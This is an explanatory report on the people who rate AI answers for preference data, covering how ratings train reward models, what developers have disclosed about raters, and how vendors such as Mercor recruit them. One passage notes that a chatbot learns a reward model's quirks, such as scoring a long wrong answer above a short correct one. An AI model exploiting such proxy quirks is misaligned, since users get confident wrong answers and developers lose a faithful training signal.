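# Who rates AI answers: the recruitment, skills and locations of the people behind preference data

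## What does a rater do, and how does a rating become training data?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that a developer first trains to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. This training alone does not make the model good at answering questions. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a model at this stage was given a sentence to complete about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with scraps of web text about gambling law, plant breeding and the calendar.

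Developers therefore train the model further, partly using people's judgements. A rater is a person paid to judge AI answers; some sources say annotator, labeler, contributor, AI trainer or tutor. Typically the rater reads two answers to the same prompt (the user's request) and records which is better and by how much. These records are preference data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer fits a scoring program, called the reward model, to the raters' choices, then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. Raters compare answers because nobody has managed to write a formula for a good one and because, as Lambert notes, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

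What a rater needs to know varies a great deal with the prompt. If a user wants a letter of complaint to a furniture shop that delivered a table with a broken leg, many different letters would do. But if a student asks how fast a solid ball is moving at the bottom of a ramp 70 centimetres high, after starting from rest and rolling without slipping, the only correct answer is about 3.1 metres per second. A student who forgets that some of the energy goes into making the ball spin will get 3.7.

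### From two answers to a stored pair

Much of what outsiders can see of the process comes from NVIDIA, a chip maker that also trains language models. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) published 40,476 comparisons and the instructions the raters followed. The prompts came from two public collections of real chatbot conversations. For each prompt, two models from a set of 17 each wrote an answer.

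The rater first decides whether to judge the item at all. NVIDIA instructs raters to skip prompts that contain a real person's private details, that call for medical, legal or financial advice, or that need skills outside the rater's group, such as coding. A rater could judge the letter to the furniture shop, but would skip a question about whether the buyer could sue because it calls for legal advice.

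Next the rater marks each answer from 1 to 5 on correctness, clarity, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness, before comparing the two. The comparison scale runs from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). It has no zero, so a rater cannot choose a tie, but can select a separate option, "neither response is valid". The rater also gives a reason for the choice in 10 to 50 words. Raters may use a search engine to check facts but may not use a chatbot. Other projects ask for a yes or no to one answer, a ranking of several, or a comment in the rater's own words, as Lodoen and Orchard (2025) describe in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

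Suppose the first answer about the ball is three lines long and gives a speed of 3.1, while the second has headings and numbered steps and confidently gives 3.7. NVIDIA's instructions put correctness above clarity and usually give length no direct weight, so the short answer should win easily. But only a rater who can do the mechanics, or can find and follow them online, will see that the short answer is correct. The rater's written reason might be "Response 2 ignores the ball's rotation, so its speed is too high."

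Both letters describe the broken leg and ask for a replacement, but one is short and blunt and the other is long and courteous. To compare them, the rater needs to be fluent in the language and have some idea of how a shop manager would take each one. A physics degree doesn't help with this. The instructions reserve "slightly better" for differences that are minor or a matter of personal preference, and the difference between these letters may well be one of them.

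Since one rater can be careless or odd, Wang and colleagues required three to five independent raters for every item. They dropped any item that even one rater had marked as having no valid answer. From the remaining scores they kept the three closest to each other, averaged them and rounded to the nearest whole number. If five raters gave the letters −2, −1, −1, 1 and 2, the three closest scores would be −2, −1 and −1, and the result would be −1, meaning the first letter is slightly better. The scores from the two raters who preferred the second letter would not count. If the three closest scores were more than two steps apart, the team dropped the item because they considered the task too subjective or thought raters had missed something important.

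The filter makes sense for the rolling ball, because a rater who picks 3.7 has made a mistake and the others outvote that rater. It is harder to defend for the letter, where the two dissenters have made no mistake. The filter also inflates published agreement figures, which measure how closely raters match when they judge the same item. Wang and colleagues report agreement of 0.89, where 1 is perfect, and attribute part of that to the removal of outlying scores and disputed items.

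### From the stored pair to the chatbot

The reward model usually learns from three pieces of text: the prompt, the answer that the raters chose and the answer that they rejected. The model is itself a language model, with a small added part that turns its reading of a prompt and an answer into a single number, the score. To connect scores with choices, developers generally use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the outcome of paired comparisons. If answer A has the score rA and answer B the score rB, then

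P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If 75% of raters prefer the courteous letter, the odds in its favour are 3 to 1, and the formula fits when the gap between the scores is ln 3, about 1.1. A split of 90 to 10 needs a gap of ln 9, about 2.2. Only the gap has a meaning: adding 100 to every score would change nothing.

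Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is −ln P, where P is the probability the model assigns to the raters' choice. The penalty is 0.69 if the model scores the two letters equally, 0.29 if it scores the raters' choice 1.1 higher than the other letter, and 1.39 if it scores that choice 1.1 lower. Over thousands of pairs, the best way to reduce the penalty is to find features of the text that go with being chosen.

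Much of what the rater recorded goes unused at this point. The formula doesn't include the written reason, and its basic form also leaves out the strength of the preference. Lambert reports that developers most often keep only which answer the rater preferred. Meta added a term for preference strength when it trained Llama 2, but removed it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. Wang and colleagues used a variant of the standard method and left out items whose average had rounded to zero.

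The formula also has no term for who the rater was. A 75 to 25 split yields the same gap of 1.1 whether every rater found the letters hard to choose between or three quarters of them come from places where a blunt letter is rude. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) drew attention to this pooling of many crowdworkers' choices, which leaves it unclear whose values the reward model encodes.

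Once the reward model is built, the chatbot can train without further help from raters. In the method NVIDIA used, the chatbot writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the chatbot more likely to give answers that score above the average of the others. Wang and colleagues used a reward model built from their English-language ratings to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an existing Meta chatbot. The chatbot's score on Arena Hard, a test of 500 difficult prompts from real users, rose from 62.4 to 87.0.

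A reward model only approximates what raters want, and the chatbot will learn the model's quirks too. The same English reward model picked the better of two short answers 84.6% of the time on RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, but the figure fell to 59.8% when the worse answer was long. Such a model could easily score the long wrong answer about the ball higher, even though the raters' instructions mostly told them to ignore length.

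### Who stands between the developer and the rater

NVIDIA bought the raters' work from two vendors, companies that recruit and manage raters and sell their judgements to AI developers. Scale AI supplied the general, STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) and coding comparisons, and Translated supplied the comparisons in languages other than English. A vendor deals with its raters through a platform, the website where they sign up, receive tasks and get paid. More than 6,400 people rated answers for NVIDIA this way. Developers can also recruit people without a vendor. Wang and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still looking for human specialists in 2025, both directly and through vendors.

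In Lambert's account of such a purchase, the developer and the vendor first agree on detailed instructions. Ratings then arrive in weekly batches, for about six weeks in a contract worth about $500,000. The developer uses the early batches to sort out misunderstandings and can expect to discard more of them than of later ones. Vendors schedule their raters weeks or months ahead, so a developer who wants people for mathematics or coding has to book early.

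The vendor may also affect the ratings. Ratings from Scale AI cluster around "better", in one direction or the other, while those from Translated cluster around the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, explicitly or not, to state stronger preferences. They also suggest that the non-English prompts, which came from an older collection, may have been easier, so that the two answers really did differ less. Because the vendor, the language and (for the general and STEM items) the source of the prompts all changed together, the comparison cannot separate their effects.

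The vendors held the contracts, obtained the raters' consent and carried out the ethical review, so a developer may know little about who the raters are.

### Other sources of feedback, and what is left for paid raters

Users supply some feedback for free, by giving a thumbs up or thumbs down or by choosing between two answers during a conversation. Lodoen and Orchard reproduce a screenshot of ChatGPT asking for such a choice, and presume that OpenAI trains on the results. This is only a reasonable guess, because according to Lambert, some companies train on these choices and others use them only to compare models.

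Automatic checks do better where an answer is right or wrong. A program can compare the student's answer with 3.1, or test whether a piece of code works, at almost no cost and as often as the developer likes. But somebody must supply the correct answer or the test, and a correct number does not guarantee an explanation that a student can follow. NVIDIA asked its coding raters to consider comments and style as well as correctness for much the same reason. A program can confirm that the letter stays under 200 words, but not that it is likely to get the table replaced.

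The main alternative to a paid rater is an AI judge, a language model that compares two answers in the rater's place. Anthropic pioneered a version in which the judge uses a written list of principles. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, while an AI comparison costs less than a cent.

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI-made preference data for the same money by training three small open models on one or the other. They estimated the cost at $1.30 for a human example and one to two cents for an AI-made one, so $1,000 bought 769 human examples or tens of thousands of AI-made ones. At every budget where they tried both, AI-made data did as well or better. On general helpfulness, human data (NVIDIA's own set) overtook it only at $13,000, and only for two of the three models.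 Human data never caught up on summaries.

This is strong evidence for a team with little money, but weaker evidence for large developers, which can easily afford $13,000. The price of $1.30 also comes from an older project with crowdworkers, so it may be too low for people with physics degrees. The final marks came from an AI judge, which might favour a model trained on another AI judge's choices. However, when two of the researchers judged 50 comparisons per task, the AI judge agreed with each of them about as often as they agreed with each other.

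Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI-made data has little noise but a good deal of bias. However, the bias in human data depends on who the raters are, because individual quirks tend to cancel out in a large group but a leaning that most raters share does not.

Paid raters still do the work that cheaper sources do badly. They judge answers that no program can verify, such as stories and letters. They also judge difficult items, because studies that Lambert cites got the best results by sending most items to an AI judge and the difficult ones to people. Wang and colleagues knew of no evidence in 2025 on how well a language model acting as a specialist would compare with a real one, either in specialist subjects or in languages other than English. According to Lambert, much human effort now goes into writing prompts and into tasks at the limit of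 what models can do.

Newer methods that mark an answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria, also use human choices. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a model that learned to write rubrics for research reports mainly from human preferences. People also still check AI judges. In a small test in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a majority of four AI judges favoured the newly trained model over the original in 63.3% of comparisons. Non-expert human annotators favoured the new model in 50.7% and called more ties.

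Companies have not disclosed how much of the preference data behind the latest chatbots comes from people and how much comes from AI judges. Lambert reports that companies often regard their human data as a major advantage over competitors, which gives them a reason to keep quiet about it.

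## What have AI developers disclosed about their raters?

Most of what the largest developers have published about their raters' backgrounds comes from a few research papers from 2020 to 2022, in which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reported survey results. The figures describe groups of about 20 to 130 people, who helped to train models that newer ones have since replaced. The same companies have published very little similar data since then, so anyone who wants to know whose preferences chatbots learn still has to rely on these figures.

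### OpenAI and Google, 2020 to 2022

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which describes how OpenAI trained a model on people's choices between summaries, includes an early survey of the raters. OpenAI had hired and trained them itself instead of using Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. It told them that the survey was optional and anonymous and could not affect their jobs. OpenAI described the 21 respondents as varied in ethnicity, nationality, age and education, but "more likely to be White and American". Filipinos made up 30% of respondents. OpenAI said it ran the survey because raters should include members of the groups a model will affect, since people may disagree about what the model should do on harder tasks.

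In 2022, Google reported on two groups of people in its description of LaMDA, a chatbot model. Everyone in both groups was in the United States. One group held test conversations with the model and included Google employees and crowdworkers. Of its 106 volunteers, 86% answered a survey, though Google counted people again if they came to more than one session. The group was 60% male, 56% were aged 25 to 34, and 91% had a degree.

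The other group, 116 people from a vendor, judged whether the model's replies were safe. They were a more mixed group, of whom 46% were women, 41% were White, 27% were Black and 23% had no degree. They marked single replies against a list of safety rules, so strictly speaking they did not produce preference data. Google tried to recruit a representative group, but conceded that its raters might still not reflect the model's users and that people aged 25 to 34 were over-represented.

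A few weeks later OpenAI surveyed a new set of raters for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. There were about 40 of them. OpenAI had hired some through Upwork, a website for freelancers, and obtained others from Scale AI. Only 19 answered the survey, just under half. (The acknowledgements thank the raters by name, which is rare.)

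OpenAI gives the respondents' nationalities as 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, with 5% each for Albanian, Brazilian, Canadian, Colombian, Indian, Uruguayan and Zimbabwean. Those percentages fit 18 answers (four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person of each other nationality), so one of the 19 respondents must have skipped the question. The nationalities of the other 22 raters are unknown, so Filipinos could make up anywhere from 10% of the 40 raters (if only those four were Filipino) to 65% (if all 22 were too).

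The answers about ethnicity are harder to interpret. Ten of the 19 chose "Southeast Asian", and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes the group as mostly from the US or Southeast Asia. Yet the Philippines is the only Southeast Asian country on the nationality list, and Filipinos and Americans together make up seven of the 18. Probably the list of ethnicities had no South Asian option and the Bangladeshi and Indian raters picked the closest one. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a later review of developers' documents, reports that 53% of these raters were based in Southeast Asia, which treats an answer about ethnicity as a place of residence. OpenAI's table covers nationality but not residence, and the two may well differ.

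Fourteen of the 19 raters surveyed were under 35. Seventeen had a bachelor's or master's degree, and none had a doctorate. Almost all the text they judged was in English. OpenAI's language detector classified 96% of it as English, and the company thought the real figure was 99% or more. Only four of the 18 raters who gave a nationality were American or Canadian.

OpenAI says that, for legal reasons, it could not choose contractors by demographic group. Instead it asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying offensive content, and took their answers into account. This is a weak substitute, because someone may feel confident about a group they hardly know. Google got a more varied pool of safety raters by asking a vendor for one.

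### Anthropic: 30 people, but not 30 equal shares

Anthropic's disclosure is the most useful of the early ones because it includes how much work each set of raters did. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) first invited US-based Mechanical Turk workers with the site's "Masters" qualification to chat with a model. At each turn, the worker picked the better of two replies. About 20 workers produced roughly 80% of the data. The team reviewed their conversations, kept the good writers on as regulars, and then hired more people through Upwork.

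This produced a group of around 30 "select" workers, roughly half from each website, who regularly received the high-priority tasks. A larger pool of Turk workers took part less often, mainly to provoke the model into harmful replies. The survey was completed by 28 select workers and 115 from the larger pool. Because nearly all the select workers responded, their figures represent the group far better than OpenAI's figures represent its raters.

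Half the select workers came from Mechanical Turk, but Bai and colleagues report that they usually supplied 80 to 85% of the group's comparisons in a given week. Turk workers chose to take on more tasks, and because Anthropic paid them by the task, they had a reason to keep conversations short. Upwork workers were paid by the hour, so longer conversations didn't reduce their pay.

If the group made 1,000 comparisons in a week, the 15 or so Turk workers would have made at least 800, about 53 each, and the 15 Upwork workers at most 200, about 13 each. At the lower figure of 80%, the average Turk worker contributed as many comparisons as four Upwork workers, and at 85%, as many as nearly six.

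This would matter if the two halves had different tastes. Suppose that, of the two letters to the furniture shop, every Turk worker preferred the short, blunt one and every Upwork worker the long, courteous one. If each person counted equally, the letters would tie, and the Bradley-Terry formula would give them the same score. But the reward model learns from comparisons, which would split 80 to 20, so it would score the blunt letter about 1.4 higher (ln 4). Anthropic does not report whether the tastes of the two halves differed. If they did, the method would not have corrected for it, because the team weighted every comparison equally and each one rested on a single person's choice.

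The same problem affects the survey results, which count people and do not separate Turk workers from Upwork workers. Of the 28 select workers who answered, 19 (68%) were White. If 14 of the 28 came from each website, the Turk half supplied 80% of the comparisons, and everyone within each half supplied the same number, then White raters' share of the comparisons could range from 49%, if the other nine were all Turk workers, to 87%, if they were all Upwork workers. To show whose preferences were in the data, a developer would have to publish each group's share of the comparisons as well as its share of the pool.

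Most of the comparisons came from Turk workers in the United States, but Anthropic gives no country for the Upwork workers. Chalkidis describes the whole group as US-based, though the paper doesn't say this. The team chose US Turk workers after trying workers from other countries and finding the quality considerably lower. Bai and colleagues based that judgement on spot checks and note that they didn't study it systematically.

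Anthropic also let its raters mostly decide for themselves what counted as helpful or harmful, though it gave them some guidance, such as not to reward false statements. Differences between raters could therefore influence the data more than they would under a long rulebook like NVIDIA's. Anthropic released about 160,000 of the comparisons for others to use.

The table compares the five groups from 2022. The percentages count only people who answered, and Google's "degree" figure includes two-year associate degrees.

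| Group | People | Answers to the survey | Under 35 | Women | Degree | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, LaMDA test conversations | 106 volunteers, 20 crowdworkers | 86% of volunteers | 62% | 37% | 91% | 62% |
| Google, LaMDA safety ratings | 116 | not stated | 45% | 46% | 77% | 41% |
| OpenAI, InstructGPT | about 40 | 19 | 74% | 44% | 89% | 32% |
| Anthropic, select workers | about 30 | 28 | 46% | 46% | 71% | 68% |
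| Anthropic, larger Turk pool | not stated | 115 | 25% | 52% | 64% | 82% |

A third of OpenAI's respondents were white, compared with more than four fifths of those in Anthropic's larger pool, although both companies were training English-language assistants in the same year. Much of this difference comes from where each company recruited. Anthropic limited its larger pool to Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, while OpenAI hired partly through a freelance website, where it could hire Filipinos and Bangladeshis. None of these groups can be assumed to be typical of raters in general, even for 2022.

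Two later projects disclosed less about their raters. Safe RLHF, which trained a chatbot on separate ratings for helpfulness and harm, started with about 200 candidates and kept 70. Cohere did not formally collect demographic data on the people who rated answers for Aya, its multilingual model.

### What developers say now

Chalkidis searched the public documents of six model families for answers to ten questions, including how each developer hires, selects and prepares its raters. The families were OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The review dates from September 2025, so the newest models in it are GPT-5 and Claude 4.

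OpenAI added the least information. Chalkidis found nothing further on who its raters were after the InstructGPT paper, from GPT-4 in 2023 through GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI said it had collected more comparisons for GPT-4 but did not give a number.

Anthropic says in general terms in its documents for Claude 3, and similarly in those for Claude 4, that it works with several "data work platforms", which are responsible for engaging and managing the workers. The workers choose between model outputs, score outputs against various criteria and try to make the model misbehave. The documents describe these tasks, but disclose nothing about the workers except that somebody else recruits them. For Claude 2, Anthropic mentioned adding some feedback in languages other than English, but did not say how much.

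For the first Gemini model, Google stated that it considers diversity of gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity in "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives". Chalkidis notes that it is unclear whether these include preference data. Google says it follows its own best practices for this kind of work, which draw on guidance from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group. Readers cannot tell from these statements how many raters there were or where they lived.

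The review concludes that the developers of all six model families, including Llama and Qwen, are fairly open about how rating works but give few details about how they select and train raters or how raters' backgrounds might affect the data. This gap in disclosure may be wider than the six families suggest, because the review left out several other developers. It excluded the French company Mistral, whose documents did not meaningfully discuss this part of training, and two Chinese projects, DeepSeek and Kimi.

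Developers now disclose less about their raters partly because the documents have changed. The 2022 papers presented a training method, so they described the raters, much as a report on a medical trial describes the patients. By the fourth or fifth model in a series, the method is no longer new. Chalkidis observes that the later documents spend less space on it and more on test scores, new abilities and attempts to break the model. Developers have also moved some of the rating to AI judges. Anthropic presented its written list of principles as a way to make values explicit instead of leaving them implicit in people's ratings. This reduces the raters' influence but doesn't remove it, because the Claude 3 and Claude 4 documents still describe people choosing between outputs.

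The fullest recent disclosure comes from NVIDIA, whose HelpSteer3-Preference paper lists raters' countries separately for each kind of task.

### Scores for transparency

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers each year on how much they publish about their models. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the 100 questions in the first edition, from October 2023, included whether a developer discloses the wages it pays for data labour, a term that covers raters. The ten companies in that edition averaged 37 out of 100.

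*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score rose to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 40. The fall somewhat overstates the change in companies' behaviour, because the 2025 edition had new questions and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Most of the points are also for things other than openness about raters. But some companies did disclose less. Developers would normally describe their raters in a technical report, and Stanford (2025) pointed out when announcing the results that Meta had released none for Llama 4 and that Google had released its report for Gemini 2.5 very late.

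Stanford also lists training data among four subjects on which the whole industry is opaque. Preference data is a kind of training data, so the lack of disclosure about raters is part of a wider pattern.

Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that submitted reports on their own models, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. The index team had to write the reports for six others, including Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

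Developers' openness varies greatly with the type of customer they serve. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell only to other businesses score about five times as many points as the rest in the "upstream" category, which covers what goes into building a model. This suggests that a developer can publish such information and stay in business. The evidence is weaker for the makers of the best-known chatbots, because they have more rivals watching them and may use far larger groups of raters.

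So far, disclosure has depended mostly on companies' own choices. Even a public promise may not be enough. British lawmakers questioned Google about its delay in releasing these documents because the company had committed to releasing them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* notes that governments increasingly require certain kinds of transparency, and argues for stronger rules where important information is still missing.

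### Why developers publish so little

Google cited privacy in 2022 as a limit on what it could report about its raters. This concern is reasonable for a small group. For example, OpenAI printed its raters' names in the same paper as a table in which seven of the ten nationalities had only one respondent each, so a colleague might have guessed who some of the respondents were. The risk largely disappears with thousands of raters and broad categories, so privacy is a weaker reason to leave out such a table for a large group.

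Commercial secrecy probably matters more. Chalkidis suggests it as one motive, along with a low regard for open science and a neglect of accountability. Secrecy explains why a developer would hide the comparisons, the detailed instructions or the names of its vendors. It doesn't really explain why a developer would withhold raters' age or sex, because a competitor gains almost nothing from learning that 44% of the raters are women. It might explain withholding their countries and qualifications, which could help a rival work out where to find good raters and what they cost.

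*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* offers a simpler explanation. It scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all five were in the middle of the ranking. The index suggests that big companies want to avoid the embarrassment of ranking near the bottom but have little to gain from ranking near the top. Rater demographics would then be easy to omit, because few customers ask for them and the answers can attract criticism.

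Some developers may not have the figures. In 2022 Anthropic's researchers talked to their regular workers on Slack every day and could send them a survey directly. A company that buys ratings through several platforms has to get each platform to ask the questions, and has to plan for this before it signs the contracts. NVIDIA published its raters' countries despite buying from two vendors, so this obstacle is not serious for a developer that wants the information. A survey of raters on Scale AI's Outlier platform supplies some of the information on education and pay that developers leave out.

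## How are raters recruited and screened?

Developers publish little about their raters, but the vendors that supply the raters recruit through public job advertisements. Workers have also told reporters what happens after they apply, many under false names because their contracts forbid them to discuss the work. People with a grievance are probably more willing to talk, so these accounts are better evidence of how recruitment works than of how most workers feel about it.

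### The routes into the work

On an open sign-up platform, people create an account before they find out which tasks they can do. Two of the best known are Outlier, owned by Scale AI, and DataAnnotation, owned by its rival Surge AI. Scale AI supplied most of NVIDIA's comparisons and also worked for Google and OpenAI. In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of the company for about $14 billion and hired its founder. Google then stopped using Scale AI. Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) reported that OpenAI was doing the same, although OpenAI had already begun to wind down the work and said that Scale AI met only a small fraction of its data needs.

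Expert marketplaces advertise particular jobs, and people apply for each one. The most reporting is about Mercor, a San Francisco company that three 19-year-olds founded in 2023 as a jobs site that used AI interviews to match engineers abroad with technology companies. It moved into training data because AI developers kept asking it for professionals. In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* named OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as its customers. By November, Mercor was also selling to developers of open models and to large companies outside the AI industry, its chief executive wrote in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026). The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor also wants Chinese AI developers as customers and plans to open an office in Asia in 2027.

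Turing, micro1 and Handshake compete for similar people. Handshake, a job-search site for people early in their careers, began to offer AI training work in 2025. Besides scientists and lawyers, the marketplaces have recently advertised for chefs, police sergeants, rental-counter clerks and experts in "North American early to mid-teen humor". Surge AI also advertises that it has lawyers who have argued before the Supreme Court, so open platforms and expert marketplaces partly overlap.

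A research panel such as Prolific is a website where people sign up for paid studies. Researchers can select participants by characteristics such as age or country, which makes a panel useful to a developer that wants the opinions of ordinary people. Outsourcing firms employ raters and assign them to a client's project. If the raters work in an office, the firm can see who is doing the work, which the operator of an online panel can't do.

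Developers also hire raters directly, as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still doing for some specialists in 2025. This lets them judge raters by their work instead of by an interview, as Anthropic did with many of its regular raters in 2022.

### One applicant's path through Mercor

Dzieza's 2026 report for The Verge and New York Magazine, reprinted as *你可能會是下個目標*, gives the most detailed account of an applicant's experience. Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers, including a woman he calls Katya. She had been a freelance journalist before moving into content marketing, where AI had automated much of the work.

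Katya saw a LinkedIn post from Crossing Hurdles offering copywriting jobs from $45 an hour. The link took her to Mercor, which asked her to turn on her camera for an interview with an AI system. She thought this looked like a scam and closed the page. A few weeks later, still unemployed, she received an invitation to apply to Mercor, looked the company up and went ahead.

Mercor pays people to refer others, which may be why another company's name was on the advertisement. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* put the bonus at $250 in January 2026. Some people promote Mercor so persistently that several Reddit forums have banned mentions of it. A screenwriter in Dzieza's report found Mercor through a link that another screenwriter had posted in a Writers Guild Facebook group. If many workers arrive this way, Mercor will find it easier to recruit people like those it already has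 than people outside their circles.

The interviewer, Melvin, was a male voice that asked Katya specific questions about her CV. Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Tampa, described a similar 2025 interview in El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei*. When she talked about a family she had helped, the AI system asked her to say more about the parent. Follow-up questions like this could expose someone who has invented a career. But an interview about past work doesn't show whether the applicant can tell which of two answers is better, and neither Katya nor Kozak describes a test of that.

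Bianet, a Turkish news site, reports that AI interviewers also analyse pace, pronunciation and filler words to judge how logically a candidate thinks. If these measures carry much weight, they could exclude good raters who are nervous or speaking a second language, even though most rating involves no speaking. Dzieza writes that many of the companies use AI interviews, which is a safer claim than Bianet's that everyone who joins these platforms goes through one.

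According to Mint, Mercor also requires a small percentage of applicants to share their screens and demonstrate their work. Workers whom Mercor moved from one project to another asked whether they would have to repeat assessments, which suggests that some projects have their own.

A few weeks after the interview, Mercor offered Katya a job. She had to sign a contract, submit to a background check and install software that monitored her computer. She signed at once. Kozak began her first tasks two weeks after her interview.

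The contract made Katya an independent contractor, with no right to overtime, sick pay or a fixed number of hours. Workers have challenged this status in lawsuits against Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI. In April 2026, Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included this challenge. Mercor's contracts also limit what workers may say about their projects. Managers refer to the developer only as "the client", and workers who discover its name may not tell even a colleague. These limits make screening harder, because experienced raters cannot show the next vendor exactly what they have done.

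Katya joined a project on Slack, where hundreds of people were writing prompts, ideal answers and rubrics. Mercor paused the project two days later and cancelled it a few days after that. Its next offer arrived at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, with a training call due to start 45 minutes later. Dzieza doesn't say whether Mercor paid her for the call.

This second job was closer to rating in the usual sense. Katya judged chatbots' conversations with what seemed to be real users, many of them apparently practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam. She marked how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was appropriate. She had joined through an advertisement for copywriters, and Mercor could not have learned much from her CV about whether she knew which tone suits Vietnamese learners of English.

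Other workers had similar experiences. Katie Williams, a video editor in Houston, told Mint that she answered an advertisement for a video editor and ended up writing captions and rating AI-made videos. A graphic designer in Dzieza's report tagged the contents of Instagram videos for Meta, alongside about 5,000 other people. So a vendor may be telling the truth when it advertises its designers and journalists, even if their work hardly uses their training.

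### Removal is a second round of screening

Katya's early jobs ended because the projects ended, and Dzieza explains why this happens so often. A developer finds, for example, that its model is weak at chemistry, so a vendor recruits chemists, who work until there is enough data for a batch. The vendor then pauses the project while the developer tests how the data affects the model. The developer may then want more of the same work, work from organic chemists only, or nothing more. Mercor's spokeswoman told Dzieza that projects can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change, and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job.

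Vendors also remove individual raters. A television producer working for Mercor saw people post on Slack that they had exceeded the target time on a difficult task, and the next day they were gone. DataAnnotation often gives no notice. One of its workers, who had a master's degree in divinity, logged in to find no tasks and a support button that no longer worked. He never learned whether he had made mistakes or worked too many hours.

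These removals could change the pool as much as the interview does. Katya's second project released tasks at short notice, and workers dropped whatever they were doing to claim them before they ran out. This favours people who are fast and free at odd hours. A careful rater who spends ten minutes checking the speed of a rolling ball may lose the next task to someone who spent two, or lose the job. Vendors that select for speed are not necessarily selecting for judgement, though this does not show that the remaining raters are worse.

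### Does Mercor accept only 1 to 2% of applicants?

Bianet reports that Mercor claims an acceptance rate of 1 to 2%, and compares this with the highly selective American universities of the Ivy League. Bianet gives no source for the claim and does not say whether the rate counts people or applications, so the best available check is to compare it with Mercor's other numbers.

Mint reports that Mercor hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025. At a hiring rate of 1 to 2%, that would have required between 1.5 and 3 million people or applications. This is possible for a company that recruits worldwide, because automated interviews cost very little and Mercor has no reason to limit how many it holds. Foody wrote in November 2026 that Mercor had more than five million experts in its network, which would fit this estimate if most of them had signed up without being hired.

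However, Foody describes these five million people as "getting paid" to train AI models. If Mercor had accepted all of them at a rate of 1 to 2%, it would have rejected hundreds of millions of others. The two claims cannot both be literally true, and the five million figure is more doubtful because it probably includes everyone with a profile.

Katya's record shows why it matters whether an acceptance rate counts people or applications. She applied for dozens of jobs at Mercor and got three, which Dzieza calls a normal ratio. If "dozens" means 36, about 8% of her applications succeeded, but a per-person rate would count her as accepted. Someone rejected 36 times would add 36 failures to the per-application rate but only one to the per-person rate.

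Even if the 1% acceptance rate is accurate, it is weak evidence of quality. Referral bonuses and free interviews attract many applicants, which lowers the rate without raising the standard. Bianet found Reddit users with doctorates who could not get a contract, and saw no pattern in who did. Some of them may have applied when no project needed their subject. To show that its screening works, Mercor would have to compare ratings made by people it accepted with ratings made by people it rejected.

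### How many raters are there?

The figures for Mercor and Scale AI cover very different groups of people.

| Vendor | Figure | Who it covers | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | over 30,000 | contractors hired during 2025 | Mint, January 2026 |
| Mercor | about 30,000 | professionals working in a week | Dzieza, 2026 |
| Mercor | 30,000 | contractors paid every day | The Star, August 2026 |
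| Mercor | over 5 million | experts in its "network" | Foody, November 2026 |
| Scale AI | over 700,000 | people with degrees | Dzieza, 2026 |

The number 30,000 appears three times, each time with a different meaning. A company that hires 30,000 people in a year may have far fewer working in a given week, since many projects last only days, and fewer still on a given day. Mercor may have grown enough for all three figures to be true at different dates, or reporters may have used one convenient number for different periods. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) also reports that Mercor pays its 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That is about $133 each, which is believable for part-time work by professionals, whereas the same total would be 80 cents each if divided among five million people.

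Scale AI's figure of 700,000 covers only people with degrees, whether or not they are working. Mercor's 30,000 counts people working in a given week, so adding the two would mix registered people with active workers. It would also count some people twice. When work at Mercor runs out, people sign up with other vendors such as Handshake, micro1 or Alignerr, so one person could easily appear in four companies' totals.

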